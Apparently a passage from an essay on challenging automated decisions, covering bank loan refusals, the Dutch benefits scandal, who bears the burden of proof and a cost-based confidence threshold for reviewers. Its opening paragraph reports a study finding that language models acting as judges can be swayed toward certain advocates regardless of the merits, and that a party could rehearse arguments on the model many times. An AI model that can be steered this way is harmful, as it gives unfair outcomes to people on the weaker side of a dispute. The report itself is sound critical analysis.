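A second AI system would be cheaper than any of these, but it would have its own weaknesses. Researchers in Ireland had language models argue both sides of real appeal cases that had divided the judges, and had another model decide. They looked for a tendency to side with certain advocates "independent of the merits of the case", as they put it in the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*, and found it in every model they tested, according to PILA's *Irish Study Finds AI Legal Decision-Makers Can Be “Talked Into” Verdicts* (2026). Human judges respond to good advocates too, but a bank could try out its arguments on the same model thousands of times before the hearing.

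Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the system and decide whether to approve it. This process could have stopped the Dutch model in 2013. People would still need a way to appeal, because even a well-justified system will be wrong about some of them.

### Who has to prove what

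A reviewer who remains unsure needs a rule for deciding. Usually, whoever makes a claim in a dispute has to prove it. If the reviewer applied this rule strictly, the loan applicant would lose whenever her claim concerned the network, because the bank has the weights, the training data and the records of other customers. In an extreme version of this problem, Dutch parents had to prove that they were entitled to the money without knowing what the authorities doubted.

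As with the bank's cutoff for loans, how sure the reviewer should be depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the decision is right, a the harm of upholding a wrong decision, and b the harm of reversing a right one. Upholding causes less harm on average only if

(1 − p) × a < p × b, which means p > a / (a + b)

If wrongly stopping a family's benefit is four times as bad as wrongly paying it, the reviewer should uphold the decision to stop it only if he is more than 80 per cent sure that the decision is correct. A flag from the Dutch model could never have justified that much confidence on its own, because 30 to 40 per cent of the flagged applications needed no reduction, even if every reduction made was correct.

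The bank should have to prove that the applicant's data are correct, that the score came from the version of the network it says it used, and that the main reason for the refusal holds for her and predicts repayment, because only the bank can prove these things. It should not have to prove that she would have defaulted. Nobody can prove that, and if the bank had to, it would lose every case or stop lending to people like her.

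A refused customer should also have to give some grounds for her challenge, or organisations would have to defend every decision in full. A receipt, a relevant fact that was left out of the network's calculation or a counterfactual that makes no sense should be enough to require an answer from the bank. The German presumption in favour of refused customers divides the burden in a similar way. If the bank won't let the reviewer or an expert examine its network, the reviewer should decide without the score.

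Someone also has to bear the loss during the review. New applicants in the Netherlands got no money until an official had finished checking them, and the wait was hardest on the families who most needed the benefit. A public office can usually recover a benefit it paid by mistake, in instalments if necessary, but it can't give a family back a home they lost while waiting. It should therefore keep paying during the review unless it has specific evidence of fraud. A bank can't reasonably lend before it has decided, but it can hold the offer open and finish the review before someone else buys the flat or the car.
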